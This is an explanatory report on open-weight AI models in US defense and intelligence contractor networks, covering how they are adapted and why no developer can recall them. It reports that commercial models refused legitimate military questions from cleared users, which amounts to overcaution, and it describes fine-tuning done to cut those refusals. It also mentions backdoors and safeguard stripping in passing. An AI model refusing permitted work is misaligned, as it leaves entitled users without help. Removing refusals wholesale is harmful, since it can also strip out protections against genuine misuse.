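# Open-weight AI models in US defense and intelligence contractor networks, and why no one could recall them

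## What is an open-weight model, and what would recalling one involve?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the file containing its weights, so anyone can download and run it under whatever license the developer attaches. The developer cannot switch off copies that other people hold. People who use ChatGPT or Claude, by contrast, never hold the file. They send text to the company's servers and get text back, so if the company shuts a model down, everyone loses it at once.

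US defense contractors now have copies of open-weight models. Meta opened its downloadable Llama models to national-security agencies and their contractors in November 2024, and other developers followed. A contractor that downloads one of these models can copy it, retrain it and run it on a network the developer cannot inspect. Someone may then discover a dangerous flaw in the original model. Car makers regularly deal with such flaws by issuing a recall. What recalling a model would involve depends on exactly what the contractor downloaded.

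### What is in the file

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models and reports that training the larger one took 2.1 million hours of processor time on NVIDIA's H100 chips. That training produced 116.8 billion weights, stored in a file of 60.8 gibibytes. The smaller model takes up 12.8 gibibytes, so both fit together on one 128-gigabyte memory stick.

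Running the file requires separate software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. An ordinary patch can fix a bug in that software, but it does not remove a model flaw, which is a dangerous behavior or weakness in the weights themselves. A backdoor is a particularly awkward model flaw because the hidden behavior appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

The model as released is the base model. A derivative starts from another model's weights and changes them, most familiarly by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, specialized set of data such as maintenance manuals or text in one language. Other methods need no new data at all: a user can merge several models into one, or prune a model by deleting some of its weights. All of this takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation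 Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department.)

Quantization changes a model by storing its weights at lower precision. At the common 16 bits per weight, the larger OpenAI model would take up about 234 gigabytes and need at least three high-end processors. OpenAI stored more than 90 percent of the weights at 4.25 bits each, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. The smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a decent laptop has. OpenAI did this before release, but anyone can quantize weights they have downloaded.

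Each of these steps creates a new file, so an investigator who searched a contractor's servers for exact copies of the original would miss every derivative. To find them, the investigator would need the lineage, a record of which model was derived from which.

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) points out that Llama, for instance, comes with a restrictive license and without its training code. A developer could write into a license a duty to stop using a withdrawn model, but the license would bind only those who choose to respect it or whom somebody can take to court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms explicitly prohibited.

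### Hosted models and self-hosted copies

A vendor-hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's machines, and customers reach it over a network. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer of such a model can update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage, and shut the whole system down. The developer can keep this control even when customers fine-tune the model. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its own interface, so the derivatives stayed on machines under OpenAI's control.

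A self-hosted copy runs on machines that the user controls, so the user's data never has to reach the developer. This is a large part of the appeal for anyone who handles secrets, and it is also why the developer does not see what happens to the model.

In a middle case, the user rents cloud servers and loads the weights there. The cloud company can stop the servers, but a customer who has kept the weights can run the model somewhere else. NTIA thought size mattered here because large and heavily used models tend to need commercial data centers, whose operators can receive a takedown request. That argument still holds for the biggest open-weight models, but it is weak for a model that fits on one processor.

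An open-weight model can also be vendor-hosted, because "open-weight" describes who may have the file and "hosted" describes who is running it on a given occasion. The Chinese developer Z.AI offered its GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then as a paid or public service over a network, and published the weights last (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

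Before that last step, Z.AI could have withdrawn the model completely, but now it can withdraw only its own service. So when an agency reports that it uses Llama or gpt-oss, readers cannot tell from the model's name whether anyone could turn it off.

### Where contractors keep their copies

A prime contractor holds the contract with the government. It passes parts of the work to subcontractors, some of which have subcontractors of their own. Software integrators assemble the pieces, including AI models, into a working system. Any of these firms can download a model or pass a modified version to the next.

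The firms' own unclassified networks are the easiest place to keep a copy. Work on government data often moves to clouds that the Pentagon grades by Impact Level (IL). DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), a guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency, sets out four:

| Level | Information it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified, with no special controls |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret |
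| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national-security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |

An IL6 cloud must serve only the government and either stand alone or connect to Secret networks. The Pentagon also has a classified tier called IL7. In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI at both levels. One is Reflection, which the German broadcaster DW describes as a startup making open-source AI. The Pentagon did not say in the announcement whether the companies will run the models themselves or hand over the weights.

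Air-gapped networks have no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Someone has to physically carry a model in, and would have to do the same with a corrected version.

DISA requires that Pentagon customers at every Impact Level be able to encrypt their stored data with keys that only they control. A cloud company without the keys cannot search that storage for a faulty model, even if the developer asks it to. The customer can destroy the key and make the file unreadable without the cloud company's help. DISA warns against using one key for too much data, because destroying it would make other files unreadable too. Getting rid of a known copy is therefore fairly easy for whoever holds it.

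### What NTIA said in 2024

In July 2024, NTIA concluded in a study of open-weight models that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access to the weights". President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023. A distribution site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI had released its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file to one another, so there was no single site to take it down from. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions.

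President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the technical point has gained support. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) had already called the release of weights irreversible. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that it would be unable to revoke access to gpt-oss. The framework by Tse and colleagues is perhaps the most telling case, because Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, helped write it. The framework has no withdrawal step for a model found after release to pose an unacceptable risk, and relies on responses by the wider ecosystem.

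Much of this literature concerns malicious holders, who strip out the safeguards and would ignore any request to stop. A defense contractor, by contrast, has a contract, a legal department and a customer who wants the flaw gone, and it would probably delete the file if the right person told it to. A recall also does not require taking the model back, just as Ford can recall a car without repossessing it.

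### The five functions of a recall

A recall, in the full sense, has five functions:

1. Identify every copy of the faulty product.
2. Notify the people who hold them.
3. Stop the use.
4. Replace or repair the product.
5. Verify that all this has happened.

American car recalls show how the functions work together. The process starts when the maker or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) determines that a vehicle has a safety defect. The maker then has to find the owners, and it can, because it merges its own sales records with the states' current registration data, as NHTSA explains. The rest of the procedure appears in NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The maker files a defect report and has 60 days from then to write to owners by first-class mail. It must offer a free remedy. In grave cases it also tells owners to park the car until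 the repair. Afterwards it reports to NHTSA how many vehicles it has fixed, every quarter for two years and then annually for three more. NHTSA turns those reports into a completion rate:

$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{vehicles remedied}}{\text{vehicles recalled} - \text{vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach}} \times 100$$

Even with a register, a legal duty and a free repair, vehicle recalls have middling results. For recalls between 2010 and 2022, the major manufacturers had fixed 61% of the vehicles by the fifth quarterly report, with yearly figures ranging from 52% to 69%. NHTSA also concedes that it has little ability to check the manufacturers' figures, so the fifth function is weak even in vehicle recalls.

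When a vendor hosts the model, it can do most of this work in a single step. Car recalls are moving in the same direction. NHTSA officials told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that over-the-air software updates can now resolve a growing number of recalls.

There is no count of the self-hosted copies in use, so a developer that persuaded a thousand holders to delete a model could not tell whether it had reached nearly all the holders or hardly any. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in a system, would help a contractor search its own products if someone had written one. For notification, car equipment is a closer parallel than cars, because states do not register it. Equipment makers notify their distribution chain and the purchasers they know of, but the developer of a freely downloaded model may not know of any purchasers.

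A developer can publish a corrected base model but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. A contractor that wanted the update would still have to repeat its own fine-tuning, quantization and testing, because the new base model would not repair an old derivative. Experience with car recalls suggests that such delays reduce participation. When makers had a remedy ready within 60 days, owners brought in roughly 80% of the vehicles; when the remedy took a year, the figure was closer to 50%. In the Takata airbag recalls, which involved old cars and a shortage of parts, Mercedes-Benz had a completion rate of 12.2%, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls.

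## How did open-weight models enter defense and intelligence networks?

Meta's published rules prohibited military use of Llama the entire time US defense contractors were adopting it. The company launched the first Llama in February 2023 (Nolan 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Later versions came with an acceptable use policy, a list of uses that the user agrees to avoid. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to US arms export rules. It also prohibits weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure, and it has no exemption for the US government.

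### The Chinese adaptation of Llama

On November 1, 2024, Reuters showed that the prohibition could do little. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and meant it to gather and process intelligence and to help with operational decisions. Reuters identified the base model as Llama 2 but gave the release date of the original Llama, so there is some doubt about which one the researchers used.

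Reuters could not confirm how capable ChatBIT was, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that they had achieved much, because 100,000 records is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most language models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers were adapting a model that Meta had already trained.

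Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the US government says has ties to the Chinese military, had separately described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Meta replied that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized, but it could do little more than object.

### An exception for US contractors

On November 4, the Monday after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US agencies working on defense and national security and to the companies that support them. Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced the decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). He mainly argued that some open model would become the world standard and that it should be an American one.

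The timing suggests that Meta may have been responding to bad publicity, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Meta's executives feared harsh regulation of open-source AI, and the Reuters story had heightened that fear, according to a New York Times article carried by Deccan Herald. But by the day of the announcement, Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into AI Factory, its internal AI platform. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also told investors the week before that he wanted the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV.

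Clegg named 14 partners and described what seven of them were doing. Oracle was building on Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help national-security teams with tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Lockheed Martin used it to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were hosting it on their secure government clouds, and IBM was bringing it to data centers and clouds that national-security agencies manage themselves. Deloitte's work was mostly civilian, in areas such as education and energy. Clegg gave no specific use for Accenture Federal Services, Anduril, Booz Allen, Databricks, Leidos, Palantir or Snowflake.

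From the start, a recall would have had to deal separately with Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, the agencies' own data centers and Scale AI's fine-tuned versions. Bloomberg reported that Meta would have no say in how agencies and partners used the technology. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the company cannot see a downloaded Llama model's inputs or outputs unless users choose to share them.

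Meta kept the ban on military use in its policy. Bloomberg and The New York Times both called the decision an exception, and later documents support that description. The ban reappears in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), published the year after the exception, and the Llama 3 policy on Meta's website still contained it in August 2026. According to the FAQ, an agency or government partner whose intended use is prohibited can write to Meta to request an exception, and Meta considers these requests case by case.

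It is unclear who has to ask Meta for permission. Clegg addressed agencies and contractors together, so a subcontractor could reasonably assume that the announcement covered it, download Llama from Hugging Face and never contact Meta. If Meta did require a request from every contractor, its correspondence would provide a partial list of holders, which could be a starting point for a recall.

### Allied governments and "dozens" of users

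On the day of the announcement, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the exception also covered agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. Israel was not included.

On September 23, 2025, Meta extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, Euronews reported the same day (Galvin, 2025). In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that further countries might follow, in consultation with the US government. He named 19 partners for the allied effort. Seven of them, including Google Cloud, Ask Sage and EdgeRunner AI, had not been on Clegg's list.

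The US government had approved Llama for its own federal agencies only a day earlier, The Sun Malaysia reported. Defense contractors were already using it, including Lockheed Martin, which had done so for most of a year.

The European expansion appears to conflict with Meta's standard terms. Under its Llama 4 policy, Meta does not license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU. A French or German defense firm building on one of those models would therefore seem to need exceptions for both its military use and its location.

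Kaplan pitched Llama to the allies on the same properties that make it hard to recall. A government can download the model without sending sensitive data through an outside AI provider, fine-tune it on secret data, host it at various levels of classification and put it on devices in the field.

Also in September 2025, Meta said in *How Meta Is Supporting US National Security With AI* that "dozens of industry stakeholders" were using Llama to equip the American military and intelligence community. This figure does not show how widely Llama was used, because a stakeholder could be a startup with one prototype or a cloud company with a hundred government customers. Meta did not name any intelligence agencies or say which versions of Llama its partners had used. Someone who discovered a flaw in Llama 3.1, for example, could not tell from this account whether special operations forces were exposed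 to it.

It also helps to separate three stages that company announcements tend to run together. A supplier may have announced that a model is available, a military unit may be testing it, or people may be using it in their regular work. The cases that Meta and Kaplan described that month sort roughly as follows:

| Who | What they did with Llama | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Intelligence and US Special Operations Command | Launched SOFChat, a generative AI platform for the whole command | Operational |
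| Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works team | Made a "virtual expert" that helped engineers write code for a government flight-simulation system | Operational, inside the company |
| Army Combined Arms Support Command | Tried out AI with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs | Tested, in a pilot project |
| EdgeRunner AI | Developed a language model that runs on consumer laptops | Built, with no named military user |
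| Amazon Web Services and Snowflake | Expanded the military branches' access on highly sensitive networks | Available, with the amount of use unstated |

SOFChat is the clearest case of military personnel using a system that includes Llama. Meta said the platform let special operations forces produce intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video footage nine times faster. Meta did not say who measured this, on which tasks, or whether the faster reports were as good, so the figures are best treated as advertising.

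For a recall, the platform's reach matters more than its speed. If a whole command relies on SOFChat, withdrawing its Llama model would disrupt daily work unless a tested replacement was ready. EdgeRunner's laptop model would be difficult to recall for a more basic reason. A laptop without a connection cannot receive a recall notice, and Meta promoted the model for situations in which service members have to stay disconnected.

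### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Nolan notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. The release therefore gave contractors an unusual chance to run an OpenAI model on their own machines.

WIRED reported on November 13, 2025 that the US military and defense contractors were taking a significant interest. They saw potential for secure systems that work offline and that they could customize, according to the summary in CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and one of its analysts contributed to the article.)

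This interest falls somewhere between the announced and tested stages, and it does not show that any unit had come to depend on gpt-oss. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks the following year, but that could just as well concern models that OpenAI hosts itself.

### The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026

Contractors and individual commands did much of the early adopting. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced department-wide agreements with eight companies for its IL6 and IL7 networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Meta.

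NVIDIA and Reflection are the two companies most directly linked to open-weight models. NVIDIA is best known for its chips but also publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection is an open-source startup. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described open source as a new effort for the department and said that relying on any one partner would be irresponsible. The Pentagon had recently fallen out with Anthropic, the maker of Claude and the only one of its original AI suppliers whose models had been running in its classified systems.

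Michael's use of "new" is a little surprising, because Meta had said eight months earlier that Amazon and Snowflake were expanding the military's access to Llama on highly sensitive networks. Both accounts can be true if Michael meant a department-wide program and Meta meant arrangements with particular branches. In that case, some copies may have reached sensitive networks before the Pentagon had a central program that might have recorded them.

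The agreements are at the announcement stage. The Pentagon said the companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products. DefenseScoop reported that it was unclear whether all eight companies already had authorization to operate on classified networks, and Pentagon spokespersons did not answer the outlet's questions.

The Pentagon said in the same announcement that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its AI platform, in the platform's first five months. This is operational use, but GenAI.mil handles data only up to IL5, below the classified levels, and the Pentagon did not say how much of the activity involved open-weight models.

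Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst who used to advise the Pentagon on policy, welcomed the wider choice of models. Users can compare answers and learn where each model is weak, and the department avoids being locked in to one supplier. The choice would also help in a recall, because people who had to stop using one model could switch to another already on the network. But the department also has more base models to watch for flaws.

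### Palantir and NVIDIA's Nemotron

Two months later, Palantir, a software company and one of Meta's original Llama partners, introduced an engine for US government agencies that runs NVIDIA's Nemotron models in isolated, air-gapped environments. TechNews' *Palantir 與 Nvidia 攜手為美國政府機構打造 AI 平台* (2026), a Taiwanese report, dates the announcement to June 29, 2026. It adds that the companies were connecting Nemotron to Palantir's existing platforms and also had critical infrastructure in mind.

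Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that agencies will be able to train the models on their own data, run them on their own infrastructure and keep ownership of the results, including the weights. Edwards (2026), in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*, also presents control over the models as the attraction.

If someone then found a flaw in Nemotron, NVIDIA could warn Palantir, and Palantir presumably knows which agencies have its engine. That would make notifying users much easier than if they had downloaded the model anonymously. People with access to each agency's isolated network would still have to make the repair.

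Palantir's product launch shows that a single integrator can bring several unrelated base models into government, though it does not show that agencies were using models built with the product daily. By then, Palantir had worked with Llama, Nemotron and, through its partnership with Anthropic, the vendor-hosted Claude. An agency that knows only that it has "Palantir's AI" may not know which developer's warnings apply to it.

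### Meta's changes of course in 2026

On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, a proprietary model whose weights it did not release. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes this as a clean break from the Llama family, which had received middling reactions from users and in independent rankings. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would also include new open models.

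On August 10, Meta released the first of these, Muse Glimmer, which it designed to run on a laptop. In an accompanying 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg argued that American open models had to become the best in the world to hold off Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 license, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. This standard software license does not ban military use.

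Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market that August, and released it on October 15 as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Even so, it runs on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory, so a contractor would not need a data center to hold a copy. The weights are available from Hugging Face and through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

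Muse Spark Open has its own license, which again prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). Meta did not mention defense in its release post, and there is no sign that the exception it made for Llama in 2024 carries over. On paper, a defense contractor is free to use the 30-billion-weight Glimmer but needs special permission to use Muse Spark Open, which is 27 times its size.

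Muse Spark Open's performance gives contractors an obvious reason to ask for that permission. Riley reports that in Meta's own benchmark results, it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2. Several Chinese open-weight models did better than Muse Spark Open at coding, but a Pentagon contractor would probably have trouble getting one approved.

As of early December 2026, no agency or contractor appears to have announced defense use of either open Muse model. That is only weak evidence that nobody is using them, because both have been free to download for weeks or months, and Lockheed Martin was already using Llama before Meta announced that defense contractors could.

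Llama remains in the products that contractors built on it, and Meta still gives it some support. In August 2026, Meta's developer site continued to list Llama 3 and Llama 4 alongside the Muse models, and it had documentation, fine-tuning instructions and addresses for reporting bugs, risky output and violations of the policy. However, neither the policy nor the FAQ commits Meta to fixing reported problems or warning other users about them.

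Meta has already partly retired one Llama model. Llama 3.1 70B is no longer available through the company's usual download process, and Meta offers Llama 3.3 70B as a "high-performance replacement". It gives no safety reason for the change. A contractor that already had the older model would learn of the replacement only by checking Meta's website.

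## What do contractors do to a model after they download it?

The model on a soldier's laptop is often a different file from the one its developer released. A contractor may have retrained it on Army manuals, shrunk it to fit the laptop's memory and built it into an application with another name. Anyone trying to recall the original would first have to identify the modified versions.

### From download to installation

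The simplest way to check whether two files are identical is to compare their hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Exact copies of a model have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one, so comparing hashes can't show that the original and the altered copy are related.

Suppose a contractor downloads gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. These are the steps it might take, though few projects would need all of them:

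| Step | What the contractor now has | Does the hash match OpenAI's file? |
|---|---|---|
| Download | An exact copy of the release | Yes |
| Format conversion | The same numbers, arranged for different software | No |
| Full fine-tuning | A new set of weights, as large as the original | No |
| Fine-tuning with add-on weights | The original file plus a small second file | Yes for the original, no for the add-on |
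| Merging | One model made from two or more | No |
| Quantization | A smaller file of rounded weights | No |
| Packaging | An installer that contains the weights and the software to run them | No, although an unaltered weights file inside it would still match |
| Installation | A copy of the package on each laptop or server | No, but it matches the contractor's own package |

Format conversion is the simplest of these changes. Server and laptop software often use different file formats, so the contractor rearranges the same numbers into a new file. The converted model should behave like the original, including any dangerous behavior, but a search for the hash of OpenAI's original file would miss it.

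Fine-tuning changes the numbers themselves, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. A cheaper method, called low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of add-on weights. For one table of weights $W$ in the model, the result is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables whose product has the same dimensions as $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the two together hold about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many.

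The contractor can store $B$ and $A$ in a separate file and let the software add them whenever the model runs. The original file then stays on the server, where an investigator could find it by its unchanged hash. Alternatively, the contractor can do the addition once and save $W'$ as a new full-size file, which doesn't match anything OpenAI published.

Fine-tuning can produce a new derivative of a model in an afternoon. Salesforce now sells agencies a platform for training open-weight models inside air-gapped networks. In a test with a federal science agency, two hours of training on satellite images raised the accuracy of one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models at detecting wildfires from 26% to 88.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Launches Missionforce Foundry for Secure Government AI*.

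Merging complicates a model's lineage. A contractor with one version of gpt-oss-20b for logistics and another for medicine could average their weights into a single model. A record listing only one of the two parent models would be misleading. None of the contractors discussed below describes merging its military models, so the practice may be rare in this field.

Quantization helps when troops have no connection to a data center. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*, Dan Tadross of Scale AI, a Marine reservist, said an enemy's electronic warfare could stop a unit from radioing back, and suggested using a smaller model that could run on a laptop. To get a model that small, a contractor can start from a small base model, quantize a larger one, or do both.

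All installed copies of a contractor's packaged model are identical, so a contractor that kept the package's hash could search every laptop it can reach for matching copies. OpenAI could not start such a search unless the contractor shared the hash.

### EdgeRunner 20B

EdgeRunner AI, the startup whose laptop model Meta had promoted, turned gpt-oss-20b into a military model that can answer soldiers' questions offline on a laptop. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) is the company's unusually full account of how it did this. Even on a MacBook Air, the base model produces 23 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

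The company started with military documents and websites. One language model summarized each document. Another used the summary and a passage from the document to write questions and answers, and a third approved, corrected or discarded them. This produced 1.6 million training records. The paper does not name the models that wrote and checked the records.

OpenAI released the model in MXFP4, a roughly 4-bit format that is good for running a model but too coarse for the tiny adjustments made in training. EdgeRunner therefore converted the weights to a 16-bit format, trained the model, and converted the result back to MXFP4. The finished file resembles OpenAI's in size and format, but its weights are different.

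The company did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs to find good settings. The model was very sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Raising the rate tenfold, with the other settings unchanged, multiplied the model's error on questions about infantry and other combat arms by about four and a half. Each finished run produces another full set of weights, so a company that kept them all would have dozens of derivatives of gpt-oss-20b. Only one became EdgeRunner 20B, and the paper does not say what happened to the others.

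FitzGerald and colleagues say the finished model has reached parity on military tasks with GPT-5, which was then one of the best vendor-hosted models. They compared the two on four tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model works on a problem before answering):

| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner 20B |
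| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner 20B | EdgeRunner 20B |

EdgeRunner 20B won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. It lost badly on the combat medic test, where its error was about 69 percent higher than GPT-5's at the same effort. A tie means only that the difference was not statistically significant, so the gap could still be large. On the small cyber test, EdgeRunner 20B's error at medium effort was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's, and this still counted as a tie.

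The general knowledge test is large enough to be more informative. EdgeRunner 20B's error there was about 5 percent lower than GPT-5's at medium and high effort, which is impressive for a model that runs on a laptop. But the company made all four tests, and it used a version of the pipeline that produced the training records to draft the questions for three of them. It removed overlapping questions, and Army officers vetted the rest, but the tests may still favor a model trained on similar material.

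EdgeRunner graded the answers with Selene 1, which the company Atla had made by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's weights thus helped determine the scores of an OpenAI derivative, although soldiers don't need Llama to use that derivative. A list of deployed models would omit this dependency. If someone discovered that Llama 3.3 misjudged certain kinds of answers, EdgeRunner might have to repeat its tests, but a warning sent only to those who had deployed Llama would not reach EdgeRunner.

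In this case the choice of grader may not matter much. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) compared Selene with graders from Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss families and found that each pair agreed at least 98.6 percent of the time. But those graders only had to tell whether a model had refused a question, which is easier than deciding whether its medical advice is right.

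EdgeRunner has since worked from other base models. EdgeRunner Medium is a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion weights. In August 2026 the company announced EdgeRunner-Camo, which it developed with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. An engineer at the center had said in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that an Army-specific model would be better at recognizing the Army's acronyms and would base its recommendations on Army doctrine.

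EdgeRunner fine-tuned Camo partly on data from CamoGPT, an earlier Army system, and used IL5 environments for sensitive data. *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, the announcement as carried by Intelligence Community News, reports error reductions of up to 37% on six new Army tests but does not name the base model. If researchers found a flaw in gpt-oss or Mistral Small, a unit that had only this announcement could not tell whether Camo was affected.

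### Defense Llama

Scale AI made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3, and began doing so before Meta announced its exception for defense work. The training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, according to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024). The company also wanted the model to write like an intelligence analyst, in the style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

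Scale used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people indicate which responses they prefer and training moves the model toward them. It used the second method mainly for tone. Tadross told DefenseScoop that his team had built many of its examples from the intelligence community's style guides (*Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*).

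Scale also set out to reduce refusals. Commercial developers train models to refuse many questions about violence, and the models still refused them on classified networks, where the users were trained and approved officials. Tadross said that an officer who asked for help with a plan during an exercise and was told to "seek a diplomatic solution" would slam the laptop closed.

In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, he asked Defense Llama which munition would destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a civilian building nearby. It produced a long answer that listed factors to consider, such as the distance between the two. Another commercial model returned an apology and a message that the question was out of its scope. Scale chose the questions and compared Defense Llama with an unnamed model instead of with Llama 3, so the demonstration cannot show how much of the difference came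 from the fine-tuning.

Tadross said in November 2024 that some combatant commands, the military's top operational headquarters, already had users on certain networks, but he would not say which ones. Scale offered Defense Llama only through Donovan, its platform for government customers, which should make the copies easier to trace. But the company also said that customers could integrate the model into command and control systems, intelligence tools and decision-support software.

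Scale AI's more recent defense work is even harder for outsiders to trace. In *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), the company reports fine-tuning a small open model to write intelligence reports for a War Department customer, but it names neither the customer nor the base model. It says the model beats systems that use frontier models, at less than 1% of the cost, and runs on devices that officers can use in the field when communications are down.

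### Whose safety tests apply?

A developer's safety tests apply only to the weights it tested. Scale created Defense Llama by changing Llama 3's weights specifically so that the model would answer questions it had previously refused. Meta's results for Llama 3 therefore don't apply to Defense Llama, and Scale or its customer would have to test the new model.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety behavior is hard to predict. EdgeRunner's military training barely changed how often gpt-oss-20b refused a set of sensitive but legitimate military questions, from 97.0% to 96.7%. The company then made a variant that refuses far less often. Someone who knew only that a model was "a military version of gpt-oss-20b" could be badly wrong about how it would respond.

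Further training can also make a model safer than its developer's results would suggest. Scale AI trained one Nemotron model to handle misuse better and reports that its score on a test of national-security and public-safety risks fell from 25.8 to 15.3, where lower is better. A second Nemotron model declined 8% of requests to sort job candidates by religion, immigration status or age before training and 59% afterward. Scale was testing its own service, so it had an interest in a good result, but the changes are large enough to justify testing every derivative again. Each round of training took little computing power.

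Even an unmodified model may behave differently on a contractor's network, because a hosted service can have filters that don't come with the weights. When FitzGerald and colleagues tested an NVIDIA Nemotron model through Amazon's cloud, some responses came back blank, which they attributed to such filters. Scale AI gives the example of an analyst on an air-gapped network who asks for a summary of reports on a chemical plant accident and then asks how to cause one. The model itself has to decline the second request, because there is no external filter.

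### Lockheed Martin's AI Factory

EdgeRunner and Scale each made models for particular users, while Lockheed Martin's AI Factory is a shared internal platform where employees can use, train and monitor many models. Lockheed put Llama into LMText Navigator, an AI Factory tool that processes large amounts of company data on Lockheed's own premises (Lockheed Martin, 2024). More than 40,000 Lockheed employees in the US were already using the tool.

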